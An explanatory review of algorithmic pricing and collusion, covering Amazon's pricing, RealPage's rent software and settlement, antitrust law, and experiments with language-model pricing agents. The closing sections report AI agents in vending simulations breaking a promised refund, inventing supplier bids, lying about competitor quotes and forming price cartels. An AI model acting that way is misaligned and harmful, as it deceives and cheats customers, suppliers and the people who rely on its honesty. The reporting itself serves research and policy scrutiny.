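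Amazon raised its price for a product roughly 10% of the time when no rival had recently done so, and over 30% of the time shortly after a rival had. After adjusting for differences between products, retailers and dates, Kim estimated that a rival's increase made Amazon about 16 percentage points more likely to raise its own price. In a stricter test, the estimate was nearly 13 points, about 3.5 times the response of the other major platforms as a group.

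Amazon matched the rival's new price in about 40% of its responses. Two weeks later, two thirds of the increases it had matched were still in place, compared with around half of those it hadn't. Matching may have helped the increases last, but Amazon may also have been better at recognising increases that reflected a lasting rise in costs.

Kim argues that this happens because Amazon attracts most shoppers when prices are equal, so it can gain more from charging them a higher price than from undercutting the rival to win the rest. Much like the resetting seller, the rival takes the risk of moving first, and Amazon keeps most of the extra profit.

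A shock that affected several retailers, such as a supplier raising its price, could still explain part of the pattern. Amazon's increases were concentrated in the first few hours after a rival's, so it is less likely that they followed only because Amazon changed prices often. Kim takes no position on whether the retailers colluded, and the price data don't show whether Amazon's software learned to follow or someone programmed it to.

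## Competitors that use the same pricing software

When rivals buy pricing advice from the same vendor, the vendor can coordinate their prices without the slow learning seen in the Q-learning simulations. Den Boer and colleagues doubted those simulations partly because both sellers started together with identical software, but a shared vendor can arrange those conditions. The advertising agency that bid for competing clients didn't need to learn anything either, because it controlled both bids.

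Competitors can share software and still compete, just as two shops can use the same spreadsheet and undercut each other. Whether shared pricing software weakens competition depends on what information the software has about rivals, whose profit it maximises, and how easily the firms using it can ignore its advice.

### Data, objectives and defaults

The main example is RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. It sells YieldStar, YieldStar's successor AI Revenue Management, and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in December 2017.

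The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says that YieldStar and its successor used competing landlords' private records, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. A landlord's website shows asking rents, but not what tenants agreed to pay or how many are about to leave. LRO instead relied on data that landlords entered themselves, which sometimes included private information about rivals.

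A vendor could use pooled data to maximise each client's own profit or all its clients' combined profit. In the opening example with two sellers, the software recommends 3.33 to both under the first objective and 5 under the second. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) explains the difference in terms of demand. The vendor can calculate how many renters one building would lose by raising its rent alone, or how many all its clients would lose by raising their rents together. The second loss is proportionally smaller, because some renters who leave one client's building move into another's. RealPage says it uses pooled rent data to estimate how sensitive renters are to price, but it isn't publicly known which of the two calculations it makes.

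A vendor could also make the second calculation by accident. If it estimates demand after raising all its clients' prices at once, it repeats the mistake of the two sellers who ignored each other's prices.

At a price of 5, each seller could earn 3.1 more in a single round by undercutting the other. A seller won't do this if the staff time needed to override the software costs more than that. According to the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, the government's complaint alleges that RealPage pushed landlords to accept recommendations automatically. Landlords who wanted to reject one allegedly had to give a business reason for each floor plan. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a report that managers accept 80–90% of recommendations, but good advice could also produce a high acceptance rate.

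A vendor may not want to recommend the price that maximizes joint profit. Joseph Harrington argues that doing so could put customers off, because a seller would earn more by undercutting a rival that follows the recommendation than by following it too. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that as more landlords join, the higher profits could help the vendor keep its customers.

### Rents in good times and bad

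Calder-Wang and Kim used conference surveys, press releases and social media to identify which property managers adopted the software and when. They matched this to annual data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. The data covered 37,216 buildings by 2019.

They first compared buildings that used the software with similar buildings that didn't. In 2009, during the recession, the software lowered rents by about 3.7%. In 2015, during the recovery, it raised them by about 2.7% and lowered occupancy by 0.7 percentage points.

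The rent cuts in the recession are good evidence that the software helped landlords react to falling demand. Landlords without it seem to have kept asking for outdated rents while flats stood empty. If the software had only helped landlords coordinate, its users would have charged at least as much as their rivals. The evidence that the software also filled more flats in the recession is weaker, because the estimated gain in 2009 was only 0.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant in the researchers' preferred method.

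The higher rents in the recovery could come from faster reactions or coordination. To separate the two, the researchers looked at how users' rents changed as more of the flats in their neighbourhood used the same product. The table shows the estimated effect of going from none of the flats using it to all of them.

| | YieldStar users | LRO users |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | +4.1% | +7.4% |
| Occupancy | −4.0 points | −5.6 points |

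As the software spreads, faster reactions should move its users' rents and occupancy in the same direction. Growing demand in a neighbourhood should also raise both rents and occupancy. Landlords maximising their joint profit would instead accept more empty flats in return for higher rents, which is the pattern in the table. The spread of the other product had no significant effect.

Rising costs could also produce this pattern if they happened to rise most where the software spread. When the researchers used zip codes instead of the smaller census tracts, neither YieldStar effect was statistically significant.

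### Testing for joint profit maximisation

An observer who doesn't know the sellers' costs can't tell from a high price whose profit it was set to maximise. In the opening example, two sellers would charge 5 if they had no costs and maximised their joint profit, but they would also charge 5 if they competed and each unit cost them 2.50.

Calder-Wang and Kim dealt with this by estimating renters' demand in ten large cities. They found that a building that raises its rent by 1% on its own loses about 3% of its renters. If all the buildings in their data raised rents by 1% together, they would lose only about 1.3%.

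From these estimates, the researchers calculated the markup that landlords would charge if they competed and the markup they would charge if users of the same product maximised their joint profit. Subtracting each markup from the actual rent gives two estimates of a building's costs. Under the correct assumption, unexplained changes in those costs should be unrelated to how closely a building's rivals resemble it, because similar rivals limit what a landlord can charge but have no obvious effect on the building's repair bills. The test favours whichever assumption fits this condition better.

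| Users tested | Years | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| LRO | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| YieldStar | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| Both, after the merger | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
| Coordination between the two products | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

A value above 1.96 is statistically significant evidence for coordination. The paper's text gives 2.67 and 2.93 for the first two tests, which don't match its table, but the conclusion is the same. Before the merger, rents fit joint profit maximisation among users of the same product better than they fit competition. There was no significant evidence that users of one product coordinated with users of the other.

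The result after the merger was inconclusive. Calder-Wang and Kim think this is because RealPage kept the two products separate. RealPage has said that neither product had access to the other's database.

The pattern suggests that landlords are coordinating through the vendor. If they were coordinating by other means, such as watching each other's advertised rents, they would have little reason to coordinate only with users of the same product. But the test only shows which of two explanations fits the data better, and both could be wrong. It also can't distinguish software designed to maximise joint profit from software that misjudges demand. In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference, Calder-Wang and Kim say that their results are "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

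### How much more renters paid

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination raised the average rent in buildings with the software by $24.90 a month in 2019. They apply this to 4.2 million flats across the country and report a total of about $1.5 billion a year. That total appears to be an arithmetic error, because their figures give $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year.

| Estimate | Extra monthly rent | Share of rent | Yearly total |
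|---|---|---|---|
| Calder-Wang and Kim, coordination within each product, 2019 | $25 | 1.4% | $1.26 billion |
| Calder-Wang and Kim, coordination among all RealPage users, 2019 | $53 | 3.0% | $2.7 billion |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2023 | $70 | 4% | $3.8 billion |

The conference slides present the $53 figure as the main result, but in the paper it is hypothetical. It assumes that the merger eventually led all of RealPage's customers to maximise their joint profit, which the test didn't establish. Even the $25 figure assumes that the coordination found before the merger continued after it, and it extends results from ten large cities to the whole country.

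The White House estimate doesn't independently confirm that coordination took place, because the Council of Economic Advisers assumed that it did, citing an earlier version of the same research. The council then calculated the cost of coordination from averages for whole metropolitan areas.

All three figures leave out the benefits of faster reactions and the landlords without the software, who may raise their own rents when competitors charge more. Calder-Wang and Kim calculate that, overall, the software lowered its users' rents in Seattle in 2009, when few landlords had it, and raised them in 2019.

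### Would landlords gain much from coordinating?

An increase of 1.4% is small for a cartel. Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that this is because apartment buildings are usually almost full.

Suppose two buildings each have 100 flats, 95 of them occupied. One raises its rent, and ten of its tenants would now prefer the other building, but only five can move there. Because the landlord would lose fewer tenants than their preferences suggest, it already charges something closer to the rent that would maximize the two buildings' joint profit, and coordination adds little. Average occupancy in the US was 94.3% in February 2026, close to the level in this example.

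Doane and colleagues also argue that sharing occupancy data can lower rents. A landlord that can't see its rivals' vacancies sets a rent that works reasonably well on average. If it can see them, it raises the rent when rivals are full and cuts it when they have space, and rivals respond to the cuts. In the model behind the article, *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over*, the overall effect is more competition.

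The capacity argument plausibly explains why the effect would be small, but it doesn't show that there was no effect. A landlord might not risk an illegal agreement for 1.4% more rent, but it would have little reason to refuse the increase if its software set the higher rent automatically. The model's prediction that shared data leads to fuller buildings and lower rents also fits poorly with the neighbourhood results, where occupancy fell and rents rose as the software spread. Two of the article's four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

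Still, information sharing can change rents even if every landlord maximises only its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes a way to separate this effect from that of collusion. The method is to calculate which costs would be consistent with the observed rents if landlords acted independently, whatever information they had. If no plausible costs are consistent with a rent, better information can't explain it, and landlords would need something like the threat of a price war to sustain it.

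### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a violation requires an agreement between at least two parties. The parties don't have to write it down or say it aloud. Courts can infer it from the circumstances, but they look for what the Supreme Court called "a conscious commitment to a common scheme" in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984).

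Purely tacit coordination usually falls outside this definition, because neither firm has committed to anything. The Supreme Court said in *Brooke Group* (1993) that such behaviour is not in itself unlawful. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint that describes only parallel behaviour fails. Plaintiffs also need evidence known as "plus factors", such as an exchange of private information or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

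One reason for the rule is that a court couldn't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices, since even a competitive firm has to consider them. Under the rule, two firms whose separate algorithms learn to punish price cuts probably haven't broken Section 1, even if their customers pay the monopoly price.

A common vendor makes an agreement easier to find, because every customer has a contract with it. Lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel, with the vendor as the hub and the contracts as spokes. Plaintiffs who allege a conspiracy among the customers also have to show a rim, which is an agreement among the customers themselves.

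Competitors can form an illegal agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that demanded minimum ticket prices and named all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court ruled it was enough that each distributor knew the plan needed the others and went along with it. By the same reasoning, landlords might be liable if each gave a pricing software vendor its private data, knowing that competitors were doing the same so that all could charge more.

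*Gibson v. Cendyn* shows the limits of this approach. Hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotel operators that used the same company's pricing software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. The guests had dropped their claim of a conspiracy among the hotels, so the court considered only whether the hotels' separate licences restrained trade, and held that they didn't. The hotels were free to reject the software's recommendations, and the guests didn't claim on appeal that it passed confidential information between the hotels.

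Even when there is an agreement, the outcome can depend on what kind it is. Price-fixing is illegal whether or not it succeeds, but courts generally judge information exchanges by their effects on competition. In December 2023 the judge handling the renters' lawsuits against RealPage let their main claims go ahead under the effects standard, which is more demanding for plaintiffs. That makes research that tries to measure those effects, like Calder-Wang and Kim's, more relevant. They suggest that a positive result from their test could count as a plus factor.

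### The RealPage settlement

Renters began suing RealPage in October 2022, after ProPublica reported that legal experts were concerned about cartel-like behaviour. The Justice Department and several states sued in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025.

The government's main allegations were that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data and to use software that aligned their rents, and that RealPage had monopolised, or tried to monopolise, the market for such software. RealPage settled with the Justice Department on 24 November 2025. According to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025), it paid no financial penalty. The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says the settlement is not an admission or evidence of wrongdoing.

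| | What the government alleged | What RealPage agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending rents | The software used rivals' private data | It will use public data and the owner's own private data, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | The models learned from rivals' private data | The data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Price limits | Recommendations could exceed a ceiling based on rivals' rents but couldn't go below the floor | Landlords can allow as much room below the floor as above the ceiling |
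| Accepting recommendations | RealPage pressed landlords to accept and made refusal onerous | Each landlord sets its own limits for automatic acceptance, and RealPage can't reward acceptance or obstruct overrides |

One exception lets a new building use private data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area until it has two years of its own data. RealPage's existing models are allowed to account for differences between states, but not between cities. The company also agreed to stop surveying landlords for private data and to keep pricing strategy out of its user meetings. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

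Doane and colleagues object that the settlement blocks the up-to-date information that would make landlords compete harder. They are partly right, because the software can no longer use a rival's private occupancy figures. But each landlord can still use its own current data, and advertised rents and vacancies are still public.

The settlement has direct rules on data and defaults, but none on whose profit the software must maximise. The closest rule is a ban on artificially lowering the number of flats that a building aims to let. Without rivals' private data, it would be harder for the software to calculate the rent that maximises competing landlords' joint profit. But it could still recommend high rents by mistake if its clients' rents move together.

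The landlords have been settling separately. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc* lists proposed judgments for Cortland in January 2025, Greystar in August and LivCor in December. Willow Bridge, which manages about 220,000 flats, followed in July 2026.

The US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge is stricter in some ways than RealPage's. Willow Bridge can't train its own software on outsiders' private data, however old, or pool rent data from buildings with different owners. It also can't agree with other landlords, even tacitly, to use a particular product. But it may use any software that complies with the RealPage judgment, including models trained on rivals' older data. Willow Bridge didn't admit wrongdoing either.

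It is slightly unclear whether the court's approval of the RealPage settlement is final. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported on the court's decision in May 2026, but its summary describes the approval as preliminary. Some states are still suing, and they dispute RealPage's argument that the federal settlement leaves them nothing to pursue, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the District of Columbia's separate case, a judge cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

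Renters have recovered money through their own lawsuits. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a federal court has approved the renters' settlement. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court hasn't decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The fund equals about three and a half months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimate. It doesn't measure the harm, because both sides settled to avoid the risk and cost of a trial.

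### New laws in California and New York

California and New York have made it easier to challenge shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such a method as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was probably illegal already. It also prohibits coercing someone to adopt the recommended price, even without a conspiracy.

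The law may matter most at the start of a lawsuit. Plaintiffs suing under California's main antitrust statute no longer have to present facts that tend to rule out independent action. More cases should therefore reach the stage where the defendant must hand over documents and explain its software, though plaintiffs still have to prove their case later.

In an early test case, plaintiffs sued in June 2026 over California petrol stations' use of pricing software from Kalibrate. According to ArentFox Schiff, the case focuses on the new law. The claim that the stations coordinated through their vendor is only an allegation, and the German petrol study, which didn't identify vendors, can't confirm it.

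New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to rented housing. It targets software that collects rents, vacancies or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord that knowingly or recklessly follows such recommendations can be treated as having agreed not to compete, even if it never communicated with another landlord. The law doesn't distinguish between public and private data, so it could prohibit software that the RealPage settlement allows. Doane and colleagues note that RealPage has challenged the law on constitutional grounds.

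### The position in the European Union

EU law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so it also covers competitors that knowingly cooperate without a formal deal. Because firms may still adapt independently to what their rivals do, purely tacit coordination is usually lawful there too.

The leading case on shared software is *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies used a common booking system, and its operator messaged them that it would cap online discounts at 3%. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. The court also held that sending the message wasn't enough to prove that an agency had read it.

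The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors apply similar reasoning to pricing algorithms. Rivals that feed commercially sensitive information into a shared pricing tool may be engaging in a concerted practice, and a firm can't avoid liability by blaming its software.

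## Language models as sellers

Rival shops could end up with similar pricing software even without a common vendor, because each could build its pricing agent on the same language model. The owner writes the objective as a sentence, such as an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and the model works out what price to set today to meet it.

Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, which needs hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, including textbook accounts of competition and price wars. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave an open-source model a monopoly without telling it how demand worked. After about 220 rounds, it settled within 1% of the most profitable price, and its explanation used standard economic reasoning: "Equating marginal revenue and marginal cost implies $1.8."

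Some firms already use language models for pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative-AI pricing tools, as has Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu. Bichler and colleagues mention some vendors' designs in which an agent prepares a price change and a human operator approves it.

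### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. They ran the main tests in December 2023 and January 2024. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to study collusion between such agents experimentally.

In each round, an agent received its objective, its cost per unit and up to 100 rounds of history, which covered both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received the notes it had written in the previous round, because a language model otherwise keeps no memory from one call to the next. It then wrote out its reasoning, new notes and a price. The agents couldn't communicate, and they weren't told the demand formula or that their rival was software. The instructions didn't mention price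 wars or punishment.

The researchers compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY" and told the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability", and the second that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Each prompt had 21 runs of 300 rounds. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but were much higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price. Combined profits with the first prompt were close to the monopoly level.

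When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price usually sells more, the agents consistently answered yes, so the second prompt added no new information. The difference came from what the prompt emphasised, and an owner could easily write either sentence without thinking about collusion.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for the much more capable GPT-5.2. They found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where Q-learning bidders had also learned to bid low.

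### Do the stated reasons explain the prices?

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model writes out reasons for its prices. The GPT-4 agents' notes contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, by a standard measure of similarity. About 60% of those 221 came from agents with the first prompt.

A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer, so the researchers tested whether the notes affected prices. They rewound a session to an early round, replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence from another session, and let it choose a price again. One sentence included the advice to "avoid constantly undercutting the competitor prices to protect profit margins". They ran 3,024 tests, using three different sentences, both agents and 12 starting rounds in all 42 sessions. The agents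 charged substantially more than they had without the inserted sentence.

This is good evidence that a note about price wars can raise prices, but weaker evidence that such notes explain the original results, since only about one in 370 sentences mentioned a price war.

The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's increase, and the response faded over several rounds. The pattern was stronger with the first prompt. It resembles the short price wars that Q-learners use as punishment, but the evidence comes from price changes that the agents chose themselves. Calvano and colleagues ran a more direct test by forcing an algorithm to cut its price, and showed that it lost money as a result.

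### Sellers with different goals, data and software

Keppo and colleagues tested whether prices stay high when the two sellers differ. They used the same market, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Most of their agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Each agent's prompt set its patience. A patient agent had a discount factor of 0.95, as in the Q-learning study, while a short-sighted agent had a discount factor of 0, so only the current round counted. The table gives averages over ten runs.

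| Two sellers | Average price | Increase over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one can see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One large model, one small model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and a fixed Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| Language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |

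If two sellers both charge 1.80 in this market, the profit gain is about 0.9. The two patient agents took 195 rounds on average to settle on this price, including the 100 rounds of similar prices that the researchers required before ending a run. With hourly price changes, that is about eight days, while the 850,000 rounds that Q-learners needed would take 97 years. Den Boer and colleagues' objection that the profits from collusion arrive too late is therefore much weaker for language models.

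A single short-sighted seller halved the price increase, because it had no reason to give up profit now for higher prices later. In the run the paper describes in detail, the short-sighted seller charged about 1.60 and its patient rival 1.65.

Unequal access to data had an even larger effect. A seller that can't see its rival's prices can't respond to a cut. In one run, the seller without this information stayed at 1.60 and didn't follow when its rival tried a higher price. The rival eventually settled at 1.55 and took more of the customers.

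Keppo and colleagues see this as support for the restrictions on data sharing in the RealPage settlement. The comparison is loose, because the experiment hid prices, which most shops display openly, while RealPage's software used signed leases and other private records.

The Q-learners had trained with each other before they were paired with the language model. Prices didn't settle within 1,000 rounds, and the figures in the table use the lower of the two final prices. The paper suggests that different kinds of software can't read each other's signals. But Calvano and colleagues' trained Q-learners also lost most of their profit gain when paired with Q-learners that had trained separately, so an unfamiliar partner alone may explain the failure.

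Pairing models of different sizes barely lowered prices. The smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, experimented more at first and gradually adjusted to match the larger one. This took 458 rounds on average, more than twice as long as with two large models.

### More sellers, and a benchmark that should move

The same paper reports that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. All three figures use the competitive price for two sellers, even though the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The last two columns below use the paper's demand formula to recalculate the competitive price for each number of sellers.

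| Sellers | Average price | Reported increase | Competitive price for that number | Increase over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Prices still fall as the number of sellers rises from three to five, but five sellers no longer look competitive. The five sellers never settled on a common price, and 1.51 is the average of the lowest final prices, so most charged more.

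The three sellers' price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for a market of that size. It is also a round number, so the agents may have settled on it without working out what was most profitable.

### Telling an agent not to collude

Keppo and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. Many customers buy nothing at that price, so the sellers earned little extra. The demand formula gives a profit gain of only about 0.14.

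The researchers then added an instruction to avoid collusion, without saying how. The average price fell to 1.04, just above the cost of 1 and 29% below the competitive price. Two sellers charging that price would earn about a tenth of what they would earn at the competitive price.

Such a prompt would be hard to recommend to a firm because, although it stopped the high prices, it also seems to have stopped the agents from pursuing ordinary profits. An owner would soon want to remove it. According to the paper, regulators would also struggle to check what a firm's prompt contains.

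Another experiment suggests that prompting against collusion may not work at all. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors in which an instruction against collusion did not reduce it but outside enforcement did. One of the study's three models was also GPT-5 Mini, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole difference in results. However, firms in this study chose quantities instead of prices.

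That market is from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which two firms decided how much of two products to make. Each firm had lower costs for one product and gradually withdrew from the other, without the firms communicating. Even firms that compete hard would have reason to specialise somewhat, so dividing up products is less clear evidence of collusion than a high price for identical ones.

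### What the agent sees

An owner chooses more than the prompt. Bichler and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, in two very different set-ups. In both, two sellers offered the same product, which cost them 0.10. Customers would pay up to 0.36, and the seller with the lower price got every sale.

In the first set-up, the agent chose one price per round after reading a round-by-round history that included its rival's prices. In the second, it decided only every 25 or 50 rounds. It received a summary of its own sales and profits at each price but no information about its rival's prices. It then assigned a probability to each of 21 possible prices, and the software drew prices according to those probabilities.

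Customers received 15% of the total gains from trade in the first set-up, where prices averaged about 0.32, and 95% in the second, where they averaged about 0.11. The version that decided every 50 rounds used the same profit-focused prompt as the first set-up, so the prompt's wording doesn't explain the gap.

To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature at a time in the market Fish and colleagues used. On the scale below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

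| Change to the first set-up | Price level |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 |
| Probabilities instead of a single price | About 1 |
| Rival's prices hidden | Roughly half as high |
| History summarised | Roughly half as high |
| All of these, with a decision every 50 rounds | 0.13 |

The information the agents received mattered much more than the form of the answer. The share of their notes that discussed the rival also fell from 96–99% with full histories and visible rival prices to 3–6% with summaries and hidden prices. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because each row rests on five runs, and runs varied widely when the researchers changed the information.

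Prices can stay above the competitive range even when one agent can't see its rival's prices. When an agent from the first set-up faced one that saw only summaries of its own results, the market price averaged 0.26 late in the run, about twice the top of the competitive range. The first agent kept returning to high prices, so the second learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable.

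### Playing against simpler software

Language models can also push up the prices set by software that follows a simple rule. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent from the first set-up with a program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise.

1. From the third round, the agent charged exactly the same price as the program.
2. Equal prices split the customers, so the program recorded a sale and raised its price.
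3. The agent matched the increase, and the program recorded another sale.
4. By round 21 both were charging 0.36, the highest price that customers would pay, and they stayed there.

This was a single run, but it resembles the matching rules that sellers already use on Amazon. Neither seller had to punish the other.

Agents that worked from summaries earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds against each of four standard algorithms that learn more slowly. They did this mostly by undercutting the algorithms while the algorithms were still experimenting. A firm could therefore have a good reason to adopt a language model even if the model never raises prices.

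The advantage didn't hold against every rival. An algorithm called coin betting uses the rival's price to calculate what each of its own prices would have earned. It kept its price one or two steps below that of an agent from the first set-up and took 71% of the profit.

### Markets with several models

Competing firms may well choose models from different companies. Lee tested this situation in September 2026 with four sellers and four cheap models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee ran each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, using a shortened version of the first GPT-4 prompt. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

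| Sellers | Average price | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT agents' prices mostly drifted far above the monopoly level, which hurt customers and sellers alike, so their negative profit gain isn't evidence that they competed. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices. As a result, prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last.

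Much of the difference between the other models came from their opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, and Claude at 2.50. Prices usually fell during the first 30 rounds and then barely moved. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00 throughout. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each seller earned less than half the competitive profit at that price.

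Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reduction was clearest in markets with one seller of each type. Results varied between pairs of models, but no individual effect was significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The model that kept prices up usually didn't gain the most. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and DeepSeek earned clearly more. Amazon sellers whose repricers reset the price face the same problem, because their rivals can charge slightly less.

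These markets also raise doubts about whether the threat of punishment kept prices high. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude agents only 18%. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to 1.50 would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 until its rivals reacted. Because rivals reacted so slowly, the sellers were probably missing easy profits. This looks more like the "spurious" collusion of algorithms that stop experimenting than like collusion sustained by an effective threat.

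A threat could still influence an agent even if nobody would carry it out. About a quarter of Gemini's notes mentioned a price war, and over a fifth of Gemini's notes and of Claude's used a word such as "collusion". A model that has learned from its training text that price cuts lead to price wars may avoid cutting prices without testing whether its rivals would respond. The experiment with inserted notes makes this plausible, but Lee warns against treating the agents' text as evidence of how they choose prices.

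### Agents that run a shop

In the pricing experiments, an agent can only set a price, but an agent that runs a whole business can also negotiate, make promises and break them.

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It was instructed to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products" from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic thought the model came close to succeeding but failed in some curious ways.

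Anthropic's partner in the project was Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The second version of its simulation, Vending-Bench, gives an agent $500 and a simulated year to run a vending business. The agent has to deal with hostile suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the average final balance over five runs.

The prompt tells the agent to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" by the end of the year. A refund lowers that balance, and neither the instruction nor the score rewards the agent for treating a customer fairly.

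| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

The first three results come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and the last from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so even Opus 5 earned less than a fifth of that.

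The higher scores came with some bad behaviour. According to TechRadar, Opus 4.6 sold a customer an expired Snickers bar, agreed to a refund, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic.

Newer models haven't consistently behaved better or worse. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models, and that the company found none of their deceptive behaviour in it. It also scored lower. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had a lower quote from a competitor, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

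These models all worked towards the same kind of score, so the objective alone can't explain how they behaved. Training also affects which ways of making money a model will use. Opus 4.8's lower scores are consistent with honesty costing money in this simulation, but the models differ in many other ways, so one comparison can't establish that.

### A price floor that lasted until someone agreed to it

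In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, so they can fix prices openly. Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival on a price for bottled water. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, it formed cartels in nine of 12 runs.

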